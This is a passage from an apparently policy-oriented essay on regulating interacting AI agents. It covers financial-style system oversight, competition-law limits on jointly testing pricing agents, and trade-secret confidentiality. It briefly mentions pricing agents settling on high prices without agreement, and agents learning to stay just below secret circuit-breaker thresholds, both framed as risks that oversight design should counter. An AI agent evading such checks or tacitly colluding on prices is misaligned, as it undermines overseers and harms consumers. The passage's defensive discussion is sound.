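Such an authority would have a harder task than financial regulators do. Banks need licences, so a regulator knows which ones exist, but anyone can start an AI agent. Even in finance, a system-wide mandate does not always prevent interaction harms. In September 2022, nine years after the Financial Policy Committee received its legal powers, falling gilt prices forced funds used by British pension schemes to sell gilts, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England had to buy gilts to stop the loop.

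### Competition law and trade secrets

Joint testing can conflict with competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell one another about their prices. If sellers tested their pricing agents together, each might learn how the others respond to a price rise. An independent tester could keep the individual responses confidential, but even the overall result is sensitive, because sellers who learned that the agents settled on high prices without any agreement would know that high prices are stable. The tester should report to the marketplace operator or a competition authority, not to the sellers.

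Secrecy also has legitimate uses. The identity company has to hide its formula from criminals. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds of automatic circuit breakers secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But companies can also cite trade secrets to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can seldom tell which reason applies.

A public authority could examine rules that competing companies may not show each other. Article 55, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, already requires EU authorities to keep confidential any trade secrets they obtain from providers of advanced models. With a similar requirement for joint tests, an authority could examine all three rules in the freelancer's case and tell one company what to change without revealing the other two companies' rules. It would first have to suspect that the three rules were interacting. The most likely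 clue would be complaints from freelancers, who would know only that their money had not arrived.
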